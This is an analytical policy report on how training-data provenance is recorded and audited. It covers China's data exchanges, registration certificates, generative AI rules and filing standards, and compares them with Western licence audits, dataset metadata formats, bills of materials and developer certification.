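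The exchanges' own totals suggest that registered deals account for much of the official estimate for 2024, which is more than 30 billion yuan. The brief covers sixteen exchanges, including several too small for the table above. Their totals come to about 37 billion yuan, but most are cumulative over several years. The comparison is rough because some totals stop in mid-2024 and Shenzhen's covers a single year, but it is hard to see how ordinary exchange sales could make up the difference.

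Beijing's figures are also hard to reconcile. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing International Data Exchange Records Nearly CNY 10 Billion in Registered Transactions* (2025) gives a total of nearly 10 billion yuan by the end of 2024, while the table gives 4.5 billion for June of that year. If both figures are correct and count the same things, the exchange handled more than 5 billion yuan in six months, after 2 billion in all of 2023. That is possible, but a change in what the exchange counts could also explain the jump.

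Estimates of the whole market vary with the definition. TMTPost's figure for 2020 includes cleaning and labelling data as well as trading it. Asian Legal Business quotes a lawyer who cites 87.68 billion yuan for data trading in 2022. The US brief puts the annual market at more than 200 billion. That would fit 2025 if the official estimate for 2024 is right, because *“数据要素×”三年行动计划取得积极成效* (刘园园, 2026) reports that the value of trade in companies' data products and services rose 39.8% in 2025. Gulf Daily News (2026) carries a much larger official figure of 6.78 trillion yuan for the "data industry" in 2025, but nearly three quarters of that is the output of software and data-resource products, including AI applications, so it is not a suitable denominator for data sales.

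The brief reports that exchanges do not publish detailed volumes and that the likely web addresses of many of them would not open, possibly because China blocks access from abroad. Research institutes, trade publications and news media release figures irregularly, often without making clear whether a number is annual or cumulative, or whether it includes deals that the parties merely registered.

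Local governments have also given exchanges reasons to show activity. In *支持数据要素市场发展实施细则* (2023), Shanghai's Pudong district offered the exchange up to 100,000 yuan for every local firm that listed a data product for the first time, whether or not anyone bought the product. 侯 and 施 count more than 60 trading venues at the start of 2025 and observe that many announced a first deal and were then hardly heard of again. CTILS counts 39 with products on sale that January. In February 2026 four national agencies adopted a policy to strictly limit the number of exchanges and merge some of them.

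Even if the 20% figure were reliable, it would overstate how much training data the exchanges record. It is a share of money, and exchanges sell analysis, software tools and reports as well as datasets. It also leaves out data that developers scrape or generate themselves. The share of a large language model's training data that passes through an exchange is probably well below 20%, and could be close to zero.

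### What AI developers buy

Robotics is the clearest case because data on physical movement is scarce and companies can't scrape it from the web, so they have to record it or buy it. JD.com, the retailer behind the robotics certificate in the first national batch, has launched a trading platform for such data, and state-funded centres where people train robots have opened in Beijing, Shanghai and elsewhere. Huang and colleagues list some certificates for embodied intelligence from the Hangzhou exchange.

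The evidence is thinner for speech and text. A developer of speech recognition would buy recordings like DataTang's Mandarin set, but Yinmu, the company DataTang sued, took them from a free public release. The Beijing exchange had about 300 high-quality datasets by the end of 2024, but the city's announcement does not break them down by type. Much of what exchanges sell comes from public bodies, and as of 2023 government agencies and state-owned companies supplied most of the data sold in Guiyang. Listings on local exchanges are often duplicates or of low quality. Records of bus journeys or business licences are useful to a logistics firm but of little use for pretraining a language model.

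In its brief, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission names no large model developer as a buyer on any exchange. It mentions two AI companies in other roles: Baidu, which runs its own labelling centres employing thousands of people, and iFlytek, a speech and language company that is among the firms with the most data on their balance sheets. The Commission says the big technology companies are reluctant to share data that gives them an advantage and have been wary of state-led exchanges since the regulatory crackdown began in 2020. It concludes that companies in China still transfer data mainly through private agreements, as Western developers do when they license text from publishers.

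The lack of public records of such purchases is weak evidence that they don't happen. The Shenzhen measures require a buyer to publish the basic terms of a contract only when it pays with city funds, and they forbid merchants and service firms to leak undisclosed trading material. If ByteDance or Alibaba had bought a text corpus in Shenzhen, the exchange and its supervisors would have a record that outside researchers lack. An official with access could check in an afternoon by searching the log for developers' names, although purchases made through subsidiaries or brokers might not show up.

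The government wants developers to buy more data. Cheng (2026), in *China to boost AI-focused data trading*, reports that the February 2026 guidelines prioritize trade in datasets suited to AI and encourage data service providers to work with AI companies on gathering data and training models. They also encourage firms to exchange data for services, orders or models. Such swaps may have no price, which would make the volume figures even harder to interpret. An auditor would need the contract because there would be no payment to trace.

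### Why firms register and list data

If few developers buy on the exchanges, the firms that register and list data must mostly want something other than sales to AI companies. The best evidence on motives is Huang and colleagues' 2025 survey of 1,049 registrants in Zhejiang, which sampled randomly across industries and districts and had a 93.2% response rate. Firms most often registered data to develop products or set product standards, to strengthen their reputation, or to stop others from copying them.

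Only 171 of the 1,049 registrants, or 16.3%, had made any commercial use of the registered data. The percentages Huang and colleagues give for that group imply that 26 had licensed their data, 13 had transferred it and 24 had combined the two. Even if no firm appears twice, these total 63, so at most about 6% of all registrants had a contract with a licensee or buyer that an overseer could follow. About 33 had put the data on their balance sheet and 25 had used it to obtain credit.

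The survey covers registrants of data intellectual property in one province, and firms that list on exchanges may differ from them. The provincial intellectual property administration runs the registry, and a research body affiliated with it helped conduct the survey. Some respondents may have preferred to mention product standards to that body rather than a loan or a subsidy.

Since January 2024, Chinese companies have been able to record data as an intangible asset if they will use or license it, or as inventory if they plan to sell it. American and international rules treat the cost of generating data internally as an expense, not an asset. Companies have a financial motive to use the Chinese option because it lets them report more assets and lower costs. *China tasks data brokers with unlocking economic value, boosting AI* (Li, 2026) reports that the authorities have formally urged companies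 to use it.

By December 2025, 136 listed companies had recorded 3.8 billion yuan of data, an average of about 28 million each. By March 2026, 417 unlisted companies had done the same, more than 300 of them owned by local governments. Beijing treats registration as the first step in a sequence that 王 and 田 describe as continuing through appraisal and the balance sheet to trading and finance. Some firms reach the financing stage. China Daily's *Shanghai secures first data product IP financing, unlocking digital asset value* (December 2025) reported that a Shanghai company had raised 10 million yuan by pledging a registered data product.

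### Data as collateral

The largest sums came from asset-backed securities, which are bonds expected to be repaid with income from a pool of assets. According to Ding's *China's Rush to Financialize Data Runs Ahead of the Market*, issuers had sold 16.3 billion yuan of data-backed securities by mid-May 2026, more than three times the total for all of 2025. Local government financing vehicles, companies that local governments set up to borrow on their behalf, were among the most active issuers. They needed new collateral because income from land sales had fallen.

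The data mattered little in most of these deals. The first widely recognised one had a top credit rating because a bank guaranteed it, and repayment depended on the borrower's finances. No one issued a security that relied only on income from data until May 2026, and a state-owned financial company guaranteed that one too, which was for 532 million yuan. In June, stock exchanges told underwriters to stop filing new applications. Regulators were concerned that some financing vehicles were using data to turn other debt into tradable securities and so get round limits on local borrowing.

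Loan guarantees reduce how far an overseer can trust the records. A lender who depended on the data would have good reason to check that it existed, that the borrower had obtained it lawfully and that someone would pay for it. A guarantee removes much of that reason, because the guarantor pays if the data turns out to be worthless. The borrower also gains from a high valuation. Lawyers and appraisers have handled the records made for such a deal, but the lender has little need for them to be true.

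Compliance checks may still stop a deal. Ding describes a financing vehicle in Zhejiang that wanted to raise money on data from its car parks, including traffic flows and payment records. The plan stalled at the compliance stage. A lawyer who advises on such cases told Ding that firms like his find compliance opinions extremely difficult to give, because few companies have kept their data in good enough order to support one. This is mildly reassuring about the compliance step, at least where the lawyer has a reputation to protect.

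The effect on completeness is probably worse than the effect on honesty. The same lawyer, Li Yongzhuo, described a "natural paradox between high-value data and public trading", in which companies keep their most valuable data to themselves and tend to trade data that is worth little. A firm that registers data to deter copying also has a reason to describe it vaguely. The exchanges may therefore have fairly good records of car park and delivery route data but almost none of the corpora that determine what a language model can do.

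The records also do not follow the data after a deal. Sheng Jing, who heads the Beijing exchange's department for data asset innovation, told Ding that once lenders have made a loan, they have little ability to see whether the data has lost its relevance or gone to someone else. An overseer who relied on the same records would have the same problem.

The accounting rules may help investigators more than the trading records do. Firms initially value their data at what it cost to produce or obtain, so a company that records a dataset as an asset needs invoices or records of wages and licence fees to support the figure. A developer has little reason to leave a purchase out of these papers, because each one adds to its assets. An investigator could compare them with the developer's own list of training data and ask about any dataset it paid for but did not declare. This method would miss data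 that cost nothing, and it would work only for developers that chose to record their data as an asset.

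## What China requires of companies that train models

Registration and exchange trading are optional for developers. Their binding duties begin with the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the measures with six other national bodies, and they took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. A company that trains a model only for research or internal use, or offers it only abroad, has no duties under them.

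Article 7 requires providers to use data and foundation models from lawful sources and to respect intellectual property. They also need consent, or another legal ground, for any personal information in the data. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model must therefore make sure the model came from a lawful source, but the article doesn't require it to find out what the original developer trained on. Providers must also take effective measures to make their training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), the stricter draft required training data to be "true and accurate", which chatbot developers might never have managed.

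Article 19 matters most to an auditor. When officials inspect a service, the provider must explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work. (A widely used English translation has "models" where the Chinese text has 规模, meaning scale.) The provider must also supply "necessary technical, data, and other supports and assistance". Officials can therefore ask for the data as well as a description of it, though the article doesn't specify how much data is "necessary", in what form or by when. Inspectors must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential, so a novelist might never learn that an inspection had found their book in the training data.

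A provider that breaks the Measures faces penalties under China's cybersecurity, data security and privacy laws. Where those laws set no penalty for the breach, officials can issue a warning, order a correction and, if the provider refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service. China has no general AI law, though *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that one has been in the State Council's legislative plan since 2023.

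### Which sources a developer may use

The Measures don't define a lawful source or list what evidence would prove that a source is lawful. A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025), supplies much of this detail. It took effect on 1 November 2025, and its Section 4 covers both pretraining and fine-tuning data.

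A developer must sample each source before collecting from it, and may not collect from it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". The developer must sample again after collection, and may not train on data from that source if the share is over 5%. A source can be a web domain, a supplier or an open-source dataset, so a large open dataset with 3% bad content passes even if some of the domains in it would fail on their own.

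The standard lists 29 kinds of illegal or unhealthy content. Eight concern "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power and harm to the national image. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, and seven concern harm to individuals, including breaches of privacy. The list does not include insecure computer code or data on making viruses more transmissible. An assessor could perhaps classify the virus data under national security, but nothing in the list would lead them to look for it.

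The evidence a developer must hold depends on where the data came from:

- Open-source datasets: the developer must comply with the licence or obtain separate authorisation.
- Self-collected data: the developer must have collection records, and may not take anything that others have clearly put off limits. This includes pages that a site has closed to crawlers through its robots file, a notice telling programs which pages to avoid.
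- Bought data: the developer must have a valid contract, and must review the data and the seller's commitments and supporting materials on its source, quality and safety. If the seller can't provide these, the developer may not use the data.
- User input: the developer must have a record of the user's authorisation. Users must also be able to turn off training on their input, for example within four clicks of the main screen.

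Some public image datasets are only lists of web addresses. Under a note in the standard, a developer that downloads the images must treat them as data it collected itself and keep its own records. Another note counts data that the developer produces as self-collected, which would presumably cover synthetic data from its own models.

The remaining rules are looser. Developers must use more than one source for each language and each type of data, and must combine any foreign data "reasonably" with domestic data. Before training, they must filter the whole corpus for illegal content.

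### How an assessor checks

Appendix B of the standard sets out how to check each requirement. The table gives the minimum samples.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Records of the 5% test, before and after collection | 10% of each set of records | No source over the limit in use |
| Open-source datasets | 10% of datasets | Every one has a licence the developer follows, or an authorisation |
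| Self-collected data | 1,000 items, then 100 more from the same selection | All 1,000 have records such as a time and source; none of the 100 was off limits |
| Bought data | 10% of transaction records | Every one has a contract, supporting materials and a record of review |
| User input | 10% of it, or 1,000 items | Every item has an authorisation record |
| Personal information | 4,000 items from all training data, plus 1,000 items or 10% of the data known to contain it | Consent or another legal ground for every item |
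| Content after filtering, for each type of data | 4,000 items by hand and 10% of the total by software | At least 96% clean by hand, 98% by software |

The origin checks allow no failures, so a company fails if even one contract in the sample is missing. The content check allows up to 160 bad items in a manually reviewed sample of 4,000.

These samples can reveal sloppy record-keeping but would rarely reveal small amounts of hidden material. If 1% of a developer's scraped pages were off limits, a check of 100 pages would miss all of them more than a third of the time. Small sets of harmful documents are even harder to find. If a corpus of ten billion documents contained 10,000 of them, a manual sample of 4,000 would have about a 0.4% chance of including any. The software check would scan roughly 1,000 of them, but it uses keywords and classifiers built for the standard's own risk list, and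 1,000 failures in a billion documents would not affect the result.

The copyright check barely examines the training data. The assessor reads the developer's policies, interviews the person responsible for intellectual property, tries test questions on the service and checks for a complaints channel. A developer could pass with thousands of pirated novels in its corpus if the service handled the test questions well.

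All of these checks start from the data and records that the developer presents. An assessor who samples 1,000 items from "all self-collected data" can draw only from what the developer has included. The sample can show whether the declared data has proper records, but not whether the developer declared everything.

### Source labels on individual samples

A companion standard, GB/T 45652-2025, took effect on the same day and covers only pretraining and fine-tuning data. The regulatory news service MLex hosts the final text in Chinese, though the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which translates Chinese policy documents, wrote in November 2025 that it had not seen a public full-text copy.

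The standard requires developers to record the source of each piece of data. For a web page, they must record the address; for a bought or borrowed dataset, its name and the organisation that supplied it; and for user input, the name of the service and an identifier for the user. When a developer attaches metadata to individual samples, the metadata must include the same details.

The April 2024 draft, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), required developers to add such metadata to every sample. The final text specifies only what the metadata must contain if a developer adds it. The compliance check is stricter, because an assessor must draw at least 1,000 processed samples for each type of source and find the details in their metadata. A developer that attached no metadata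 would presumably fail, though it could argue that the main text never required any.

Sample labels would help an overseer answer several questions. For example, if a user complained that a company had trained on her chats after she opted out, an inspector could search the training data for her identifier. The standard recommends removing or disguising personal details and storing the key separately, so the inspector would also need the key. Web addresses are less useful for investigating planted malicious data, because an attacker may have restored the original page since the crawl. The standard recommends testing for poisoned data, but the test is optional in an assessment.

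The rule on AI-generated data directly affects distillation. A developer that collects the output of a generative AI service for fine-tuning must record the provider, the version, the date it obtained the data and a data identifier. The rule appears only in the section on fine-tuning. It also refers to AI "services", which the standard defines as services to the public, so it may not cover output from a developer's own unreleased model.

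The standard also comes closer than the registration system to tying data to a training run. Developers must keep training data separate by batch and give each batch an identifier, and the assessor checks the system logs for this. Using the sample labels and batch identifiers, an inspector could in principle follow a document from its web address to the batch that contained it. But the standard doesn't require fingerprints of the data, so a developer could later change a batch's contents without changing its identifier.

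Developers must also delete temporary data left over from filtering a fine-tuning set. This protects the people in the data, but it could destroy the evidence of what the filter removed. The standard itself sets no minimum period for keeping source records, unlike the rules for registration agencies.

### The filing before launch

The two standards matter mainly because of a procedure called filing (备案). Article 17 of the Measures requires a security assessment and a filing for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers almost every chatbot and image generator open to the public, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), which compares the Chinese and British systems.

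China has two filing requirements, which people often confuse. The older one covers many kinds of algorithms, including those that recommend videos or rank search results. Companies complete it online, and its public list had 5,822 entries in November 2025. The newer one covers generative AI models and is much more demanding. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers about both in 2024. They described the first as largely a formality and the second as repeated testing of the model by the authorities.

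The Guangzhou city government's guide to the model filing, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists the steps:

1. The company notifies the provincial office of the CAC and receives a form.
2. It assesses its own service, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If it is not satisfied, the company changes the documents or the model and applies again.
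4. The provincial office passes the application to the national CAC, which reviews the documents and tests again.
5. If the service passes, the CAC issues a filing number and publishes it.

The company has to describe its training data and submit a safety assessment report, labelling rules, blocked keywords, test questions, and its service and privacy terms. It must also provide two kinds of test account, one with its extra content filters on and one with them off. The guide's list does not include the training data or samples of it.

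The officials who decide the application see documents and a working model. The company, or a firm it hires, would normally draw the samples that Appendix B describes, and officials would read the results in the safety report. They could ask for the data under Article 19, but the guide does not make this routine. Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify what companies submit. The main evidence that officials can check for themselves comes from the test accounts, and everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected those tests to focus on content.

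The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports that 1,245 services had completed the model filing by 31 October 2026, up from 190 in August 2024. In September and October 2026, 133 services completed it, a little over two a day, which leaves the national office little time to review any one company's data.

Another 955 applications had gone through registration (登记), a lighter procedure for products that call a model someone else has already filed. The Guangzhou guide does not require a safety report for registration. Every application already on the market must display the name and the filing or registration number of the model it uses. Outsiders can therefore identify the filed model behind a Chinese chatbot, but not the data it was trained on, because the public entry for a filing does not describe the training data.

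### Whether a certificate counts as proof of source

No published national rule lets a registration certificate count as proof of source in this filing. The Interim Measures don't mention certificates, and neither the two standards nor the Guangzhou guide lists them among the documents that prove where data came from. Another city may accept them informally, but there is no published example. The standards omit them partly because both appeared in April 2025, more than a year before the national registration guidelines, although the older intellectual-property certificates already existed.

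A certificate could still become part of an assessment indirectly. Both standards require a developer that buys data to review the seller's supporting materials, which could include a certificate. An assessor might accept it as evidence of lawful origin, much as the Beijing court did, but would still look for the contract, the seller's commitments and the developer's record of its own review. A certificate would help less with scraped data, because it does not show when and where the developer collected each sampled item, which the assessor needs to see.

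The data standard also recommends that developers collecting fine-tuning data for a specialist field, such as medicine, choose data certified by the industry or by a recognised third party. An exchange might argue that its certificates qualify, but they cover rights over the data, not its quality, and the assessor treats this item as optional.

The two systems already record some of the same facts. A certificate lists the dataset's name and rights holder, and the data standard requires developers to record the name and supplier of any dataset they obtain from outside. An inspector with both records could try to match them by hand, but this would work only if the supplier was also the registered holder and nobody had renamed the dataset. A certificate number in the developer's record would make the match reliable.

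### Content control and enforcement

The order of the risk list reflects a main purpose of the rules: controlling the content that AI services give the public. In 2023, the Carnegie Endowment described information control as a central goal of China's AI regulations, and Zou and Zhang's legal analysis stresses the Measures' concern with the safety of information content. CSET wrote that the 2024 draft of the *Basic Safety Requirements* focused primarily on preventing output that the Communist Party finds objectionable, a category in which CSET included pornography and copyright infringement as well as criticism of the Party.

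China's concern with politically sensitive text helps an overseer because it gives the government a strong reason to make developers record their sources. But it also steers the checks toward that text. Assessors have detailed instructions for recognising separatist material, and the keyword list must contain at least 200 terms for each of the eight political and legal risks. There is no comparable list for dangerous biology, so officials who wanted to check for it would have to extend the standard or rely on Article 19.

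Both standards are formally voluntary. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the "T" in GB/T 45654 marks it as a recommended standard, and Appendix B is labelled as for reference. But GB/T 45654 is written to support filing, and Pi and colleagues call it the de facto benchmark for that process, so a company that ignored it might be unable to launch. Some app stores now refuse new apps without an algorithm filing number, and companies that skip filing can face takedowns, fines and, in extreme cases, criminal charges against those responsible.

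Scholars have disagreed about whether registration amounts to licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Zhang, who reports that lawyers have seen many firms merely register their assessments, and Matt Sheehan, who argues that officials turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. The lawyers' accounts mostly support Sheehan, because officials can keep a model offline while it goes through repeated changes. One lawyer said that a company can't really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again. A company that passes by fixing its chatbot's answers may never need to change its training data.

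Local governments also have reason to want companies to succeed. Shenzhen offers up to one million yuan for each algorithm a company registers, according to Pi and colleagues. The provincial offices that check applications work for the internet regulator and do not pay these subsidies, but they operate in places that compete for AI firms.

Enforcement is probably weakest after launch. Companies must report changes to their filed information within ten working days, and GB/T 45654 requires them to repeat their in-house safety assessment after an important update. Developers may retrain a model on new data several times a year, and they decide for themselves which updates are important. CSET doubts that the stricter parts of the standard are enforceable, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new versions quickly. Even in 2024, when there were fewer filings, a lawyer told Bit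 Wise that the CAC was struggling with the volume and was considering reserving the full procedure for high-risk models.

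## Dataset records in Europe and North America

Europe and North America have no counterpart to China's registration agencies. Some laws there require developers to publish training-data summaries, but records for individual datasets are voluntary, and researchers and companies write most of them. A typical dataset is on Hugging Face, a large hosting site for AI models and datasets, or on GitHub, which mainly hosts software. It has a description page and sometimes a licence, which states what others may do with the data. An overseer would probably start with the licence, because it is often the only evidence that anyone had permission to use the data.

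### How reliable the licences are

In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers and lawyers, checked the licences of 1,858 text datasets from 44 collections that developers widely used for fine-tuning. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. Annotators gathered every licence they could find for a dataset on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code (a site that linked research papers to their data), in the dataset's paper and in its collection. They then looked for a licence that the dataset's creators had applied to the data. They ignored Hugging Face labels that someone else had uploaded and licences that covered only the accompanying code.

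The annotators sorted the datasets by whether the licence allowed commercial use, only non-commercial use or only academic use. If a dataset had several licences, they applied the strictest. The table compares their results with what the three sites showed.

| Site | No licence listed | Same category as the audit | More permissive than the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% |
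| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% |

The columns overlap because a site that listed no licence is also counted as agreeing with the audit if the annotators found none, or as too permissive if they found a restriction. After the search, only 31% of the datasets still had no licence. For most of the others, the creators had stated their terms somewhere, but the hosting sites had not recorded them.

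The paper reports that 66% of the Hugging Face licences were in a different category from the audit's, but this figure seems to include datasets for which Hugging Face listed nothing. Hugging Face gave a category for 569 datasets, and 309 of those (54%) differed from the audit. It labelled 462 datasets as allowing commercial use, and these labels matter most to a developer. The annotators agreed with 176 of them. For another 164 they could find no licence from the creators, and for the remaining 122 the creators had allowed only non-commercial or academic use. Mahari and colleagues think the usual cause was that contributors mistook a licence on the code for a licence on the data.

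Some of these errors depend on a legal judgement. The annotators treated OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to build competing models, as a non-commercial licence. These terms made up 12.3% of the licences recorded, and they may not bind people who did not generate the data themselves. The audit also relied on creators' statements about their own datasets and did not establish whether the creators had the right to license the material.

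*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. An overseer who checked only that the dataset had a licence would have approved it. A Danish rights holders' group forced the withdrawal of Books3 in 2023. In a separate lawsuit over pirated books, a US court held that Anthropic's training was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not, and the company settled for $1.5 billion.

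### What lies beneath a licence

In a later Initiative study, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) traced 3,916 public datasets back to the websites, recordings and models they were built from. Measured by quantity of data, 21% of the text, 26% of the speech and 33% of the video had a licence that restricted commercial use, but 99.8% of the text, 78% of the speech and 99% of the video had at least one source with such a restriction. A dataset's own licence is therefore a poor guide to its sources' terms. The higher figures do not mean that nearly all the material was off limits, because one restricted source is enough to count.

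OpenAI's models, or others with similar terms of use, generated much of the restricted text. The annotators recorded which model had generated each synthetic dataset, and the most common entry, at 15%, was ChatGPT with no version given. A company that suspects distillation might therefore be unable to identify the exact model, even with a careful manual search.

Permission can also change after a dataset's release. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 of the web domains behind three large pretraining collections, using archived copies of each site's robots file and terms of service. Between mid-2023 and April 2024, the share of text from sites that completely barred at least one AI organisation's crawler rose from about 1% to between 5% and 7%. On the largest and best-maintained sites, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%.

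Websites blocked some developers' crawlers more than others. Among the most important sites in one collection, those that barred OpenAI's crawlers held 25.9% of the text, while those that barred Meta's held 4.1%. A useful record of a web page would therefore include its address, the crawler that collected it and the date of collection.

A developer can honor a website's opt-out even for text collected before the site opted out. *Apertus* (2025) documents an open Swiss language model whose developers ranked websites by how much text they supplied and selected the top million in English and the top million in other languages. They read the robots.txt files of the sites still online as of January 2025 and applied any blocks to their whole 2013–2024 collection, deleting the blocked text. If a site's file was unavailable, they kept its text.

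Restrictions also disappear as data passes from one user to the next. Jewitt, Li and colleagues traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application. In one example, 1,656 applications on GitHub use all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a popular model for comparing sentences that has a permissive licence. Its makers list 21 training datasets. Nine have no declared licence, and three have share-alike licences, which require anything built from the data to use the same terms. Among chains with a known licence at every step, share-alike terms on the dataset reached the application only 4.7% of the time.

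The study could follow only the 7.1% of models on Hugging Face whose makers declare their training datasets there. Jewitt and colleagues don't know whether those makers are more careful about licences than the rest. For the other 93% of models, an overseer has no declared dataset to look up.

### What the formats record

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, the oldest of the common formats, as a standard set of questions for dataset creators. The questions cover a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, processing, intended uses, distribution and maintenance. The answers are prose, which suits a person studying one dataset but is slow to search across hundreds. Hugging Face's dataset cards are a similar but shorter format, and *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024) criticises their limited structure and searchability.

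*Croissant* (2024) introduced a machine-readable format with a common vocabulary for describing machine-learning datasets, so that a program could load a dataset from any hosting site. In February, MLCommons (2026), the industry group behind Croissant, announced version 1.1, which adds provenance. A record can now link a dataset, a file or a single entry to its source data, the processing steps, and the people or software that carried them out. It can also include consent terms and usage rules that a program can check before using the data.

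The Data & Trust Alliance, a non-profit consortium of large companies, designed its standards for businesses that buy data. Bobbit's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists the eight areas they cover: source, lineage (what has happened to the data since), legal rights, privacy, date of generation, type, intended use, and restrictions. A committee at OASIS, a standards body, is turning the Alliance's standards into a formal one. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened a first draft, dated 7 May, to public comment until 12 June.

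IBM, which helped write the original standards, tested them on its own data-approval process. IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) reports faster reviews but gives no figures, and notes that other changes at the company contributed. The draft included a yes-or-no question about whether a dataset was anonymised. After the test, IBM recommended asking instead which privacy tool the supplier had used, because "anonymised" has different legal meanings. An overseer could also check that answer much more easily.

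### A record filled in

The AI Alliance's *Dataset Specification*, written for an open catalogue of datasets, combines Hugging Face's dataset card with fields from the Data & Trust Alliance. The table fills in some of the required fields for an invented dataset, BoatFix QA. It contains 18,000 questions and answers about repairing small boats, which a fictional company, Marlow Data, made from posts on a hobby forum.

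| Field | Marlow's entry | What an overseer could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | BoatFix QA 1.0 | Search for it in a developer's files |
| Unique identifier | A random 36-character code | Tell this record from others with similar names |
| Curated by | Marlow Data Ltd | Contact the company |
| Licence | CDLA Permissive 2.0 | Compare it with the source's terms |
| Source datasets | BoatFix Forum Archive, with a link | Read that dataset's own record |
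| Collection and processing | Removed duplicates from 30,000 posts, then rewrote them as questions and answers | Ask for the program and its logs |
| Producers of the source data | Forum members; a language model | Ask which model and version |
| Consent documents | Web address of the forum's terms of use | Read the terms as they stood when Marlow copied the posts |
| Dates of generation | March 2019 to June 2025 | Look for posts from outside those dates |
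| Personal information | Usernames | Search a sample |
| Privacy tools | A script that replaced usernames with numbers | Run it on the original posts and compare |

This record is better for tracing data than a Chinese registration certificate. It names and links to the parent dataset, which the Chinese form has no field for, and the specification requires a new identifier for every new version and derived dataset. In Croissant 1.1, Marlow could record the same history as links that a program could follow from the questions back to the forum.

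The record has familiar weaknesses. A vague answer such as "a language model" is enough to fill the field. The identifier is only a label, so it would stay the same if Marlow replaced the file. Cryptographic commitments address this problem. The record also doesn't show who trained on BoatFix QA. The AI Alliance would have no list of users to give an investigator, because it aims for openness and bars datasets that restrict who can download them.

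The catalogue's rules also restrict the data that is hardest to trace. Contributors must affirm that they own the data or have the owner's permission to release it, and the AI Alliance is limiting web-crawled datasets, which supply much of the text used for pretraining, until it has tools to filter them.

### Bills of materials

A bill of materials starts from the finished product instead and lists its components. Software companies already use these bills to record the licence and origin of each component in a program, so that customers can find out whether they are running a faulty or wrongly licensed one. If a developer fine-tuned a chatbot on BoatFix QA, a complete bill for the chatbot would list that dataset. An overseer could then trace a model to its data, which neither Marlow's record nor a Chinese certificate allows.

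Two formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, are in use. SPDX, a widely used software format, is gaining profiles that represent datasets, models and the relationships between them (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*). CycloneDX has an extension that treats a model as a component with its own provenance and licence obligations. Tools can compare the licences recorded in these formats and flag conflicts.

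The tools depend on licence texts being available, but 96.5% of the permissively labelled datasets in the sample lacked the text that makes the label legally usable. A tool that builds a bill of materials from Hugging Face's public information would also have no training data to list for most models. The developer could fill these gaps from its own files, but an overseer would then have to rely on the developer's word for the added information.

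The table shows who stands behind each format.

| Record | Who writes it | Who checks it | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | The dataset's creator | Usually nobody | No count; Mahari and colleagues saw fewer by 2023 |
| Croissant file | Hosting sites, automatically; provenance needs the owner | Software can check the format but not the facts | Over 800,000 datasets on Hugging Face alone |
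| Data & Trust Alliance and OASIS fields | The data's supplier or an in-house team | The buyer's or company's own reviewers | Fields available in Hugging Face cards; OASIS draft published in May |
| SPDX or CycloneDX bill | The model's developer, often with software | Customers, with scanning tools | Common for software; no count for AI models |

The Open Data Institute's Croissant figure is impressive but reveals little about provenance, because Hugging Face and Kaggle generate the files themselves, according to slides from NeurIPS, a large AI conference. A site can automatically work out a dataset's file types and column names, but not whether the forum's members agreed to Marlow's use of their posts. An overseer would need to know how many owners have filled in the new provenance fields, which the figure does not show. Common Crawl's adoption of version 1.1 is encouraging, since so many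 pretraining sets derive from Common Crawl's data.

### Certifying the developer

Fairly Trained, a non-profit, certifies AI companies and products rather than datasets. Its *Licensed Model Certification* requires all training data to come from one of four sources: a contract with someone who holds the necessary rights, an open licence suited to the use, the public domain worldwide, or the developer's own property. The same rules apply to any outside model the developer builds on and to any model that generated its synthetic data. A developer that fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers would have to show that ChatGPT met the standard.

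The developer must also have a robust process for checking its suppliers' rights and recording the data used in each training run. Records for each run go beyond what the Data & Trust Alliance or Croissant requires and, if honest, would give an investigator something close to binding.

To be certified, a company fills out a short online form and then makes a written submission, which Fairly Trained reviews, sometimes asking for more information. Fairly Trained re-evaluates the certificate every year. The published procedure does not include sampling the data, reading the training logs or testing the model. A company with more than $10 million in annual revenue pays $500 for the submission and $6,000 a year for the certificate, which would not cover much inspection of a corpus of trillions of tokens.

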